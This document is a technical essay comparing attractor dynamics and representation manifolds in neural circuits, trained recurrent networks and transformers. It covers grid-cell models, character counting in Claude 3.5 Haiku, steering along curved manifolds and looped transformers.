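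In practice, the search has to stop at some tolerance. If a ring has a radius of 1 and the search accepts any state with q below 10⁻⁸, a state could move 0.00014 per step and still pass as fixed. If it kept moving at that rate in one direction, it would cover 2 degrees in 256 steps but 81 degrees in 10,000. A dense circle of "fixed points" could therefore be either an exact ring attractor or one of the slow loops that Ságodi and colleagues found in their trained networks.

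### A ring from two pairs of patterns

Cueva, Wang and colleagues trained networks on the heading task in *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system by optimization of recurrent neural networks* (2020). Some units responded mainly to heading, like the fly's compass neurons. Others responded to heading combined with turns in one direction, like its P-EN neurons. When the researchers sorted the units by preferred heading and averaged their connections, they found the wiring of the hand-built model, including the displaced connections of the turn-sensitive units.

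The connections of a single unit show little of this. Langdon and colleagues explain that the orderly structure in such networks lies on top of connections that look random, and that it would have been extremely hard to find without the hand-built models as a guide. The cosine weights of the ring model show how so much order can hide. They rest on the identity

cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) = cos θᵢ cos θⱼ + sin θᵢ sin θⱼ

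If the weight from unit j to unit i is J₁ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)/N, the total input to unit i is

J₁ (C cos θᵢ + S sin θᵢ)

where C is the average of rⱼ cos θⱼ over all units and S is the average of rⱼ sin θⱼ. The connections reduce the activity of the whole population to two numbers, then send those numbers back out along two fixed patterns. Each number needs a pair of patterns, one to read it and one to write it. A matrix built from a few such pairs is called low-rank. For 1,000 units, the full matrix has a million entries, but two pairs contain only 4,000 numbers. The ring model's uniform inhibition adds a third pair, which networks can do without if their units saturate at high activity.

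Turning the head uses the same patterns in a different arrangement. The sine term that moves the bump is

sin(θᵢ − θⱼ) = sin θᵢ cos θⱼ − cos θᵢ sin θⱼ

so C now feeds the sine pattern and S feeds the cosine pattern with its sign reversed, which rotates the point (C, S) around the ring.

Adding a random number with a standard deviation of 0.016 to every weight makes any one unit's connections look like noise, because with J₁ = 4 and N = 1,000, the largest structured weight is only 0.004. But when the population's activity forms a cosine pattern, the small contributions of the structured weights add up and reproduce the pattern at twice its size. The contributions of the random weights mostly cancel, leaving a shapeless pattern a quarter as large as the one from the structured weights. Averaging the 1,000 weights that share a given difference in heading reduces the noise to 0.0005, which makes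 the cosine in the weights visible again.

A ring attractor doesn't have to be low-rank. Langdon and colleagues note that narrow connection profiles can have high rank (each extra wave in the profile adds two to the rank). They also say it is unknown whether low-dimensional connectivity underlies the manifolds of trained networks in general, or of brains. Finding an orderly average also doesn't show that a network relies on it. They describe a case in which two methods gave contradictory accounts of how networks trained on a decision task represented irrelevant stimuli. When researchers altered the networks' activity and connections, only the account based on a small circuit of interacting patterns held up.

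### Same fixed points, different shapes

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) trained thousands of networks with several architectures on a few simple tasks to test whether different networks learn the same solution to a task. In one task, the network had to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of three inputs, which makes eight possible memories. The networks developed eight stable fixed points, arranged like the corners of a cube, and the transitions between these points were the same across networks.

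The geometry was less consistent. A comparison based on canonical correlation analysis tended to group the networks by architecture, even though their fixed points had the same layout. Two networks can therefore get a low alignment score and still solve a task in much the same way.

Some of this agreement was inevitable. A network that holds eight memories through a delay of any length needs at least eight states that stay distinct, and one that holds an angle needs something close to a loop. The task doesn't determine other properties, such as the distances between states, the exact weights and, as Ságodi and colleagues found, how many points on a slow loop are truly stable. We can still use the shared topology to predict features of a brain that does the same task, but it is much weaker evidence that the brain and the network do the task with similar parts.

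A torus would be more surprising, because nothing in the task of tracking position on a floor requires a periodic code.

### Grid-like units

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to report position and found some units with repeating firing fields and others that fired near borders or in bands. The repeating fields often formed square lattices, unlike the triangular lattices of real grid cells. Banino and colleagues (2018) also reported grid-like units in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, using outputs that resembled place cells. They interpreted this to mean that such units emerge in "a generic network trained to path integrate".

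Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, tried to explain why. In a simplified version of training, a unit's map r, which is its activity at each position, changes approximately as

dr/dt = −λr + Σr

Here t is training time, λ is the strength of a penalty, and Σ gives the similarity of the target outputs at each pair of positions. The equation has the same form as the one for a ripple on the ring. If Σ depends only on the separation between positions, each spatial wave grows at its own rate, and the strongest wave in Σ comes to dominate.

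If the target outputs are simple Gaussian bumps, the strongest component is uniform, and no lattice forms. Subtracting a wider bump from each target gives it an inhibitory surround, which can cancel the uniform component. If the surround is twice as wide as the centre and the cancellation is exact, the strongest components are waves with a wavelength of about 6.5 times the centre's standard deviation, and they grow equally well in every direction. The theory predicts that a further constraint, such as keeping activity non-negative, favours combining three of these waves at 60 degrees to one another, which makes a triangular lattice.

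*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) is the fuller version. According to its highlights, networks trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells. However, the derivation depends heavily on the training targets, and velocity does not appear in it.

### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks, concentrating on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before. Most learned to path integrate, defined as an error below 10 centimetres. Few developed grid-like units, even though a network needed only one unit above a threshold score for six-fold symmetry to count.

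The targets made the difference. Coordinates and Gaussian bumps did not produce lattices. Targets with a surround did, but only in a particular form. The earlier papers described a centre and surround of equal height, while their code used a "difference of softmaxes", which scales the two bumps to the same total. This detail matters because, with equal heights and a surround twice as wide, the uniform part of Σ would be about 100 times stronger than the best wave. Schaeffer and colleagues then tried 1,086 runs with other differences of Gaussians, all within the range where the theory allows lattices. One run scored better than the softmax networks, and two others that differed from it only in their random seed did poorly. (Beating the softmax networks is a stricter test than having one grid-like unit, so this isn't comparable with the count for the full sweep.)

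Almost all of the successful networks had only one module, while the real system has several, and the module's spacing grew with the width of the targets. Experimenters choose that width, so they also set the spacing, which means it can't count as a prediction. Schaeffer and colleagues made the targets more like real place cells by giving them several fields each and widths from 6 centimetres to a metre. The networks then tracked position just as well but had no grid cells.

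Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied within weeks in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. They argued that the results agreed with their theory, because hexagonal grid cells appear robustly when it predicts them and don't appear when it doesn't. This is a fair objection to treating the share of networks with grid cells in the sweep as a probability, since that share depends on which settings the researchers include. A theory that forbids lattices for some targets also isn't refuted when those targets produce none. But the reply doesn't answer the other half of the criticism, because the theory's condition for a lattice concerns the targets, not path integration.

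Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered with further experiments. The two groups had disagreed about how sensitive the lattices were to the width of the targets, partly because the original study covered widths of 8 to 20 centimetres and the reply only 11 to 13. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the wider sweep with 4,096 units, as in the reply, and lattices still appeared at some widths and not others. They also tested new code from Sorscher's group that produced square lattices from Gaussian targets. The code used dropout, which randomly silences units during training, and a different architecture. With little or no dropout, the networks still path-integrated well but the lattices disappeared.

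As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, Sorscher's group had itself shown in the 2019 paper that feedforward networks with no velocity input can develop grid-like units when trained on the same targets. A torus in such a network can't come from path integration.

The torus depends on the lattices being aligned, and path integration does seem to contribute to this. Markus Pettersen and colleagues found that, without path integration, lattices tend to fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees, whereas networks that also integrate velocity align them in a single module.

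### Adding other constraints

For the brain to supply the targets that the theory needs, place cells as a population must treat all positions alike, and each must have an inhibitory surround. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) compared these requirements with recordings of place cells and found that neither was likely to hold.

Other researchers have obtained lattices by constraining the network's states. In *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023), a step of a given length on the floor moves the state the same distance regardless of the direction of travel. The paper reports that this constraint was crucial for hexagonal patterns in several types of recurrent network. Schaeffer and others later obtained several grid cell modules in *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations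 for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells* (2023) by combining path integration with other objectives, including one that keeps the states for different positions apart. Path integration may therefore be one of several pressures that together favour grid cells.

### A torus that does not do the integrating

In the attractor model of grid cells, the cells on the torus help update the position estimate. Networks that develop a similar torus can work differently. Researchers found that some trained networks could still path integrate without their grid units, and that path integration depended mostly on units with striped maps.

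*Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration* (Chu and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. The network splits movement across the floor into two directions and tracks each with its own ring attractor. Grid units then combine the signals from the two rings. The rings' two independent angles already define a torus, so persistent homology could find one in this network as well as in the hand-built model. Silencing the grid units should disrupt path integration only in the hand-built model, which would distinguish the two designs.

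### What a matching unit can show

A close statistical match between a network and neural recordings also doesn't establish that the two work the same way. One earlier study reported that weighted sums of a trained network's units predicted activity in mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as activity from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues compared the published scores with the participation ratios of retrained networks, and found that networks with higher-dimensional activity scored better. More dimensions give a regression more patterns to combine, so part of the match may have little to do with grid cells. They caution that the correlation is only preliminary evidence, although their 2023 paper cites similar relationships in studies of vision and hearing.

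Arguments from these models can also be circular. A public reviewer of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, an article on such models, describes two ways to use them. If we take the biological constraints as given, grid cells in a trained network support the idea that the brain uses grid cells for the trained task. If we already know what grid cells are for, the network can help identify the constraints. But a researcher who adjusts the constraints until grid cells appear can't then cite them as evidence for that function.

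Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that trained networks are more reliable guides to the variables a population must represent than to the tuning of its neurons, because a few variables can be spread over many units in many ways. Head direction fits this well, since a network that remembers an angle has to keep a loop of distinguishable states, however its units are tuned. A network could track position without a torus, though. Predictions made before the recordings would be stronger evidence than a resemblance found afterwards. The hand-built attractor models yielded some such predictions, including that pairs of grid cells would keep the same relation across environments and during sleep.

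## Which ideas and tools carry over to transformers

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer has no feedback within a pass through its layers, but it may still need to track a continuous variable. The best-studied case is a count of characters.

Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters and isn't given the line width. To predict a break, it has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last newline, compare the total with the length of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. The researchers removed the newlines from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted breaks in the right places with high probability.

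### Tuning curves and tiling

Because of superposition, Gurnee and colleagues plotted tuning curves for sparse features rather than single units. They used a dictionary of 10 million features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and averaged each feature's activation at each position in the line. They found the ten features they compare to place cells this way. These features had smooth tuning curves, and two of them were active at most positions. The curves widened as the count grew, which is also common when animals perceive number.

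These ten features were enough to reconstruct the model's average state at each count quite closely, which is evidence that their smooth tuning wasn't just a chance find among 10 million features. Dictionaries of different sizes also produced very similar curves, whereas an arbitrary tiling should become finer as the dictionary grows. There was some splitting, with three features that covered roughly characters 20 to 45 but responded most strongly to lines of different widths. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* argues more generally that no single sparse feature covers a whole curved manifold, although a group of them can reconstruct it.

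### Why the curve has ripples

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance. The curve's intrinsic dimension is therefore one, and its embedding dimension is about six. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model stores the count along a straight line.

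The 95% figure is weak evidence by itself, because six components would capture 91% of the variance in the independent random walks described earlier. We learn something from the shape only when we ask how it helps the model.

If 150 evenly spaced counts lay on a straight line, their vectors would have very different lengths. Transformers rescale their vectors before each computation, which removes most of that difference. Giving each count its own dimension would avoid this problem but take 150 dimensions. A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise, and fitting it into so few dimensions causes the ripples.

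To see why, suppose we want directions for values around a circle, each similar to its neighbours and unrelated to the rest. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, should then drop quickly from 1 to 0 and stay there. With only five dimensions, we have to build that peak from a constant and two waves, as when we truncate the Fourier series of a tuning curve. For a very narrow peak, the similarity of two values separated by θ is

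s(θ) = (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

This reaches zero at 72 degrees, falls to −0.25 near 104 degrees and climbs back to 0.2 at 180 degrees. The first zero is at 120 degrees with three dimensions and at 51 degrees with seven. More dimensions therefore give finer resolution, but any limit on their number leaves rebounds. The model's count vectors showed such rebounds.

Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the others. These points also settled into a rippled curve. Ripples are therefore a sign that many ordered values share a few dimensions, whatever process arranged them.

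### Turning one curve against another

Neuroscientists align two manifolds to compare recordings, and attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads do so as part of the model's computation. One manifold is a curve that represents the number of characters so far in the current line. The other is a curve, carried by newline tokens, that represents the width of the line they end. Boundary heads align the two to compare the current count with that width.

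A simplified version uses circles. Let the count i lie at angle ωi and the width k at angle ωk, and suppose the head turns the count forward by ωε before comparing the two. The attention score is then proportional to

cos ω(k − i − ε)

The score is highest when i = k − ε. With ε = 5, the head attends most strongly to the newline at character 45 of a 50-character line, and at character 75 of an 80-character line. If both codes were one-dimensional, the score would be a constant times i × k, which would keep growing along the line instead of peaking at i = k − ε. The head's weights shift the code for the count, roughly as the displaced connections of shifter cells shift a bump of activity.

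Gurnee and colleagues found this rotation in the weights. They trained a probe for each count and each width, then multiplied the probe vectors by a boundary head's query and key weights. The resulting count and width curves lined up with a small offset. They did not line up when the same probes were passed through a random head in the same layer, so fitting probes to labels can't explain the result.

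A single head cannot distinguish every number of characters remaining, because its response rises to a peak and falls again. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a head whose output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. The model uses several such heads with different offsets, and their combined output traces a curve in two dimensions that separates all the values. The researchers compare the features these heads activate to boundary cells, neurons that fire at particular distances from a wall.

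The count also comes from several heads. Five heads in the first layer each write along a nearly straight line, and the sum of their outputs is curved. This sum predicts the count with an R² of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 with 11 heads across two layers.

### Deciding whether the word fits

Late in the network, the model has to compare the number of characters remaining, r, with the length, w, of the next word it predicts. The two quantities lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a weighted sum can compute w − r directly. If the result is positive, the word doesn't fit. Jazayeri and Ostojic proposed this arrangement for brains.

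A flat boundary derived from the average states separated real cases where a newline came next from the others well, with an AUC of 0.91. This means it would rank a random newline case above a random other case 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from the model's predictions of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues think the real decision is more complicated, since it also has to handle words made of several tokens.

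### Changing the count

The strongest evidence that the model uses these curves comes from experiments that change them. When Gurnee and colleagues erased the count subspace in one early layer, the model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. As a control, they erased random subspaces of the same size.

They then perturbed the model's state along the manifold. One prompt stopped 42 characters into a line, just before a word that wouldn't fit. At the last two tokens, in three early layers, the researchers subtracted the average state for 42 and added the average state for another count. Changing only the six dimensions of the subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. An equivalent substitution worked for the number of characters remaining.

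A curve that came only from smoothness or from averaging over labels would give no reason to expect such specific effects. However, the substitutions used a single prompt, and they don't show whether the network would return its activity to the curve after a push away from it, as an attractor network would.

The account also predicted a mistake in line breaking. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters @@, which mark positions in a common format for listing changes to code. Inserting @@ into the prompt drew these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the line break. Without an inserted string, the probability of a newline was 0.79, and most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect on it. The most disruptive strings were mainly those that appear in code, and strings that drew more attention away from the newline tended to lower the probability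 more.

### What distance along the curve means

Similar curves appear for dates, colours and years. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) ask when distances on such a curve match distances between the things it represents. They assume that each value of a variable has its own direction, which changes continuously with the value. They also assume that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity between their directions is a decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between the values, with g(0) = 1.

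The first assumption already gives the curve the same topology as the variable. The second fixes lengths along it. Two vectors of length 1 are separated by a squared distance of 2 − 2g(d²). For small d, g(d²) is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the squared distance is about −2g′(0)d². Adding up small steps along any path gives

length on the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the variable

Cosine similarity can therefore encode the whole geometry even if it is uninformative for distant values, because only small steps enter the sum.

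Modell and colleagues tested this on years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small and on an OpenAI model's vectors for dates and colour names. They measured length along the manifold through links between nearest neighbours, as Isomap does. For dates, this length had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them, while the evidence for colours was weaker. The years in GPT-2 small lay in almost perfect order, but recent years were too far apart. GPT-2 was released in 2019, and when the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year), the fit became nearly linear, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910.

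Smoothness alone could produce high correlations here, because the lengths of nearest-neighbour paths through independent random walks are also proportional to the number of steps between two points. But random walks with equal steps would have fitted a linear scale of years, and GPT-2's representation did not. The evidence for a logarithmic scale is weaker, because the researchers chose it after the linear one failed. They also had to reduce the OpenAI vectors to a few principal components, although the discarded components often contained clear structure. None of these tests involved changing a representation to see whether the model's output changed too.

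### Steering along a curve

Researchers often steer a model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, which moves them in a straight line. If the model represents a variable on a curve, a straight line between two points on the curve passes through activations that are not on it.

*The Shape of Beliefs*, by Sarfati and colleagues, tested this by prompting Llama-3.2-1B with lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. Varying the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100 traced one curve in the residual stream, and varying the standard deviation traced another. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 moved the predicted mean but also made the predictions much more spread out. Steering along a curve fitted through the intermediate states kept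 the spread close to 100. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, an independent replication on the forum LessWrong, found the same difference between straight and curved steering.

Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the state for a new mean and standard deviation by adding the displacements along the mean curve and the standard deviation curve, but the result did not match the real states. The two variables therefore interact, and a separate steering curve for each would work only near the point where the curves meet.

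In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of steering in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The researchers averaged its activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, then fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. They moved the activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the first curve or in a straight line, and measured how far the outputs strayed from the second curve.

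They also worked backwards from a path along the output curve, searching for activations that would produce it. The last two columns show how well the recovered path matched the activation curve, with a straight line for comparison.

| Task | Output deviation, curved steering | Output deviation, straight steering | R² of recovered path | R² of straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
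| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Curved steering reduced the deviation by a factor of 2.8 on average. Probability passed through Tuesday and Wednesday along the curve from Monday to Thursday, but tended to jump between non-adjacent days along the straight line.

Some of this follows from how Wurgaft and colleagues built the curves. A curve through Tuesday's average state should produce Tuesday's usual output at that point, even if the days have no natural order in the model. The paper also reports that distances along the two curves correlate at 0.89 to 0.999, but unrelated states would produce a high correlation too. If 26 letters had states equally far apart, joining them alphabetically in both spaces would make the distance along each curve grow with the number of letters in between.

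Straight-line distances between activations are a fairer test because they don't depend on the order in which researchers join the points. They correlated with distance along the output curve at 0.89 for weekdays but only 0.36 for ages. The backward search is also better evidence because its target was the outputs rather than the fitted activation curve. Joining the averages in a shuffled order would show how much of the steering advantage depends on the natural order. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* addresses the related problem of assuming a shape in advance by comparing candidate shapes on the same data. It found circles, lines and clusters for different features of time.

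Prior associations are less likely to explain the results of the paper's grid experiment. The model read a random walk over a 5 × 5 grid whose positions were labeled with arbitrary words, so it could learn the layout only from the prompt. Steering along one fitted coordinate moved the predicted position horizontally with little vertical change, and steering along the other moved it vertically with little horizontal change.

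### Probes for curves in superposition

A standard linear probe fits one direction. *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields* (Yocum, Allen and colleagues, 2026) proposes linear field probes, which assign a direction to every value of a variable. The paper proves that the geometry of these directions determines which functions of the variable a linear readout can compute. If the days of the week lie on a flat circle, for instance, every linear readout is a single wave around the week plus a constant, so none can respond equally to Saturday and Sunday and ignore the other days. Extra dimensions make such a readout possible.

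Sarfati and colleagues trained probes of this kind for nine means. Accuracy on new data rose from 0.87 in the first layer to 0.99 in the last, and probes for neighbouring means were similar. Much of that similarity could come from overlap in the inputs, because lists with means of 350 and 400 contain many of the same numbers. The LessWrong replication also found that an apparent drop in the probes' dimension at the last layer disappeared with a different training algorithm. It couldn't reproduce the reported accuracy of interpolating between probes, even with the original code. The steering results are therefore better supported than the details of the probe geometry.

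Superposition creates a further difficulty. The residual stream at a song's title may carry its release year together with its genre, its language and much else. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, treats the state as a sum,

x = φ(z) + η

where φ(z) is the curve for the year z and η is everything else. His Manifold Probe first finds the function of the year that a weighted sum of the activations can predict best. It then finds further functions uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Finally, it regresses the activations on these functions to recover the curve's directions.

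Modell applied the probe to Llama 2-7b's representations of 29,503 songs, films and books, keeping half for testing. The best-predicted function was close to the year itself. After the first five functions were rotated to make them easier to interpret, they roughly picked out decades, with R² values of 0.34 to 0.44 on the test works. Testing on new works guards against curves created by the labels, but the method also assumes that the year is independent of everything else in η. If the older works in the data were mostly songs and the newer ones mostly films, part of the curve would represent the type of work.

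To check that the model uses the curve, Modell added vectors from the curve to the activations at the end of 1,400 titles and asked the model for the release year. In the earlier layers, this made the model more likely to answer within two years of the target year, with the largest effects at layers 8 and 14. The effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20, although the year remained about as predictable from the activations in those later layers. Attention had probably already passed the year on to later tokens, so changing the activations at the end of the title no longer affected the answer.

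## Where the comparison with transformers fails

Activations in language models form curves and rings that resemble those in brains, and moving the activations along some of these shapes changes the model's output. Neuroscientists usually infer more from a ring of population states, for example that the circuit can store a heading or correct an error. These inferences rely on facts about brains that seldom need to be stated, such as that neurons feed back on one another, and many of these facts don't hold for a standard transformer.

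### A ring without recurrence

In a ring attractor, the same connections act on the activity at every moment, so a state that they leave unchanged persists. During one pass through a transformer, a state goes through each layer once, and each layer has its own weights. Layer 11 might move a state that layer 10 left unchanged. A ring of weekdays may only be the set of states that earlier layers produced, just as cells can inherit a ring from their inputs. We can't infer from the ring's shape that the model would hold a state on it or bring back a state that had left it.

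The default fate of a push also differs. In the ring model, activity decays unless the connections replace it, so persistence needs an explanation. A transformer layer instead adds its output to the residual stream:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + gₗ(hₗ)

Each transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a perturbation to the stream keeps its full size through the whole network if no layer responds to it. Persistence along a curve is therefore weak evidence of an attractor in a transformer. Shrinkage does need an explanation, because some layer must add a vector that cancels at least part of the perturbation.

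### Depth is not time

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, acknowledge that transformers lack the inherent dynamics of recurrent networks, but treat layers as moments in time. They followed the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B through 64 half-layers, one before each attention step and one before each feedforward step. They plotted each coordinate of the stream against its rate of change, and the resulting paths made 10.74 rotations on average. But any activation that rises and falls will circle in such a plot, because the point moves right while the rate is positive and left while it is negative.

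They also found that a coordinate's values at successive half-layers correlated strongly, above 0.8 even early in the network. Addition alone can produce correlations this high. If a coordinate has a variance of 1 and the next step adds an unrelated output with a variance of 0.25, the old and new values correlate at 0.89.

Some arguments from motor cortex fail when depth is treated as time. Low tangling, for example, matters only if the same rule governs every visit to a state. A transformer's path can cross itself and leave the crossing point in a different direction each time, because different weights act on each visit. A smooth path through the layers also doesn't show how the same states would change at another depth.

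The path is also short. If a push shrank by 1% per layer, 72% of it would remain after Llama's 32 layers. Neuroscientists tell a lasting memory from a fading one by waiting longer, but in an ordinary transformer they can't follow the push past the last layer.

### Transformers with a loop

A looped transformer does apply the same weights repeatedly, running a block of layers many times before it produces each token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) trained one called Huginn and plotted how each token's state moved over the repetitions. Many states settled at fixed points. Some moved in orbits, such as the state for the "3" in a maths question about a three-egg omelette, and others drifted steadily in one direction. The training objective did not explicitly encourage any of these patterns.

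Those plots showed selected tokens. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested four looped models on 256 maths questions. Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama model settled quickly, while Ouro was still drifting after 128 repetitions. Each layer in a settled loop had its own fixed point, so the state kept repeating the same cycle. Over a full test set, about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to settle. After a long prompt describing the model's persona, the rate was 0.14%, and 2.8% of questions contained at least one such token. The researchers chose their thresholds by eye, so these rates are approximate, but such tokens were rare at every setting they tried.

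These fixed points differ from those of a ring attractor. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn's state followed similar paths from different random starting points. The input, which the model feeds into the block at every repetition, therefore determines where the state ends up. When a ring attractor loses its input, its state depends on where it was before. Huginn is good evidence that a transformer with a loop can have restoring dynamics, but not that it stores values on a continuous attractor.

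Blayney and colleagues attribute the stability partly to this repeated input. The linear part of the update does not shrink a perturbation without it. In the converted Llama model, which has the repeated input, the linear part multiplies a perturbation by 0.48 per repetition even along the slowest-fading direction, so less than 0.3% of the perturbation would remain after eight repetitions. The nonlinear part can change this figure.

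According to *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether looped models should learn fixed points. The paper identifies one practical benefit: once states settle, repetitions of the loop can share the data that attention stores about earlier tokens. In a model whose training had not produced suitable fixed points, sharing this data reduced accuracy on maths questions from 50.6% to 21.2%. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes a model designed to refine its state until the state almost stops changing, which gives it an attractor.

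The role of the orbits is unclear. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) notes that an orbit might support the computation or just be a slowly decaying oscillation that delays settling. It also cites work in which looped transformers with the same architecture and task performance ended up in different kinds of motion, which suggests that no particular kind is necessary.

### A cache instead of a bump

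The fly's compass stores a heading by keeping its neurons active. A transformer instead caches the key and value vectors of every earlier token for its attention heads to read. The cached vectors don't change as the text gets longer, so they don't drift the way a bump of activity does. They also don't compete, so if a text mentions Monday and then Thursday, both remain available, whereas a ring attractor would have to drop one.

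A transformer that represents a variable on a ring need not make the same errors as a ring attractor. In a ring attractor, a bump of activity tracks heading by adding each turn to its current position, so any error carries over into the next position. When Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters, its attention heads attend to the last newline at each token, so a wrong count at one token doesn't necessarily affect the next.

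Text generation does create a feedback loop, because the model takes each token it produces as input. But each token carries little information, at most about 17 bits if there are 100,000 possible tokens. A perturbation to the model's activations that leaves the chosen token unchanged has no effect through the text, although it can still affect later tokens through the cache. A model can preserve a number indefinitely by writing it down, but this resembles a set of separate stable states more than a continuous attractor.

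Changing a model's state at a single token can nevertheless have lasting effects. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) changed the state of Llama 3 8B Instruct at the first token of its answer to "Why is the sky blue?". The model refused to answer, and its states at later tokens also moved into the region associated with refusal, although only the first had been changed directly. The change reached the later tokens through the generated words and the cache.

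Huginn can also pass a state directly from one token to the next. When Geiping and colleagues started each token from the previous token's final state, the model settled in one or two fewer repetitions on average. Passing on the state is closer to persistent activity than a cache is, but most of the model's information about the earlier text is still in the cache.

### Many features in one stream

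Researchers can isolate the cells of one grid module and examine their activity alone. The residual stream has no comparable groups of units, because it holds many features in superposition.

A torus in a transformer's residual stream may mean only that two circular features vary in the same prompts. Suppose a model represents the weekday on a circle in one plane and the month on a circle in another. Over all combinations of weekday and month, the sums of the two vectors form a torus, even if no part of the model ever combines the weekday with the month. A torus in grid cells is informative because the floor the animal walks on isn't periodic.

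Researchers usually need labels to isolate one feature in a transformer, and if there are too few examples, the labels alone can produce a ring. Even when the feature has been isolated, erasing its subspace can damage other features that overlap with it. We therefore can't treat a curve in the residual stream as the state of a separate circuit, as we might with a module of grid cells.

### Coordinates are not cells

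Cells A and B, from the start of this report, fired fastest for north and east. We could describe the same circle with two new coordinates, (A + B)/√2 and (B − A)/√2, which peak at north-east and south-east. In a brain, this changes only the description. A and B are still the cells that emit spikes and form synapses, and no neuron could have the second coordinate as its firing rate, because it is negative for half of all headings.

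The choice of coordinates in a residual stream is largely arbitrary. If we rotated them all and adjusted the weights to match, the model would give the same outputs, apart from details of how it rescales vectors. A tuning curve for one coordinate therefore doesn't identify a cell type, and mixed selectivity in that coordinate needs no explanation. The feature tuning curves from Claude 3.5 Haiku avoid this problem, but they depend on the dictionary that defines the features.

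The coordinates aren't completely interchangeable in practice. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes a few huge activations that appear in early layers and then stay almost constant, whatever the input. Removing even the largest few makes a model collapse. These activations can also make unrelated vectors look similar. If two vectors both have a coordinate of 100 in the same position, and their other parts are unrelated and have length 10, their cosine similarity is 0.99.

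### Noise, samples and tokens

Neurons' firing varies randomly, and researchers can study what happens after this variation pushes activity slightly off a manifold. In mice, activity tended to return to the head-direction ring after such pushes. A transformer, by contrast, computes the same activations each time it reads the same text, apart from rounding. Its states still scatter around a curve, mostly because the prompts differ in ways unrelated to the variable the curve represents. A tight curve is therefore not evidence that the model has pulled stray states back.

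Corrupted text is a closer equivalent to noise in the input. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) adds typing errors and other corruptions to text, then compares the model's states for the clean and corrupted versions at every layer. Its measures distinguish disturbances that shrink with depth from those that build up.

Both fields have incomplete samples. A neuroscientist records only some of an animal's neurons while it moves through its surroundings. An interpretability researcher can record every unit in a transformer, but only for the prompts in the data set. If all those prompts are news articles, a curve found in the model's activations for dates may not describe its behaviour on novels.

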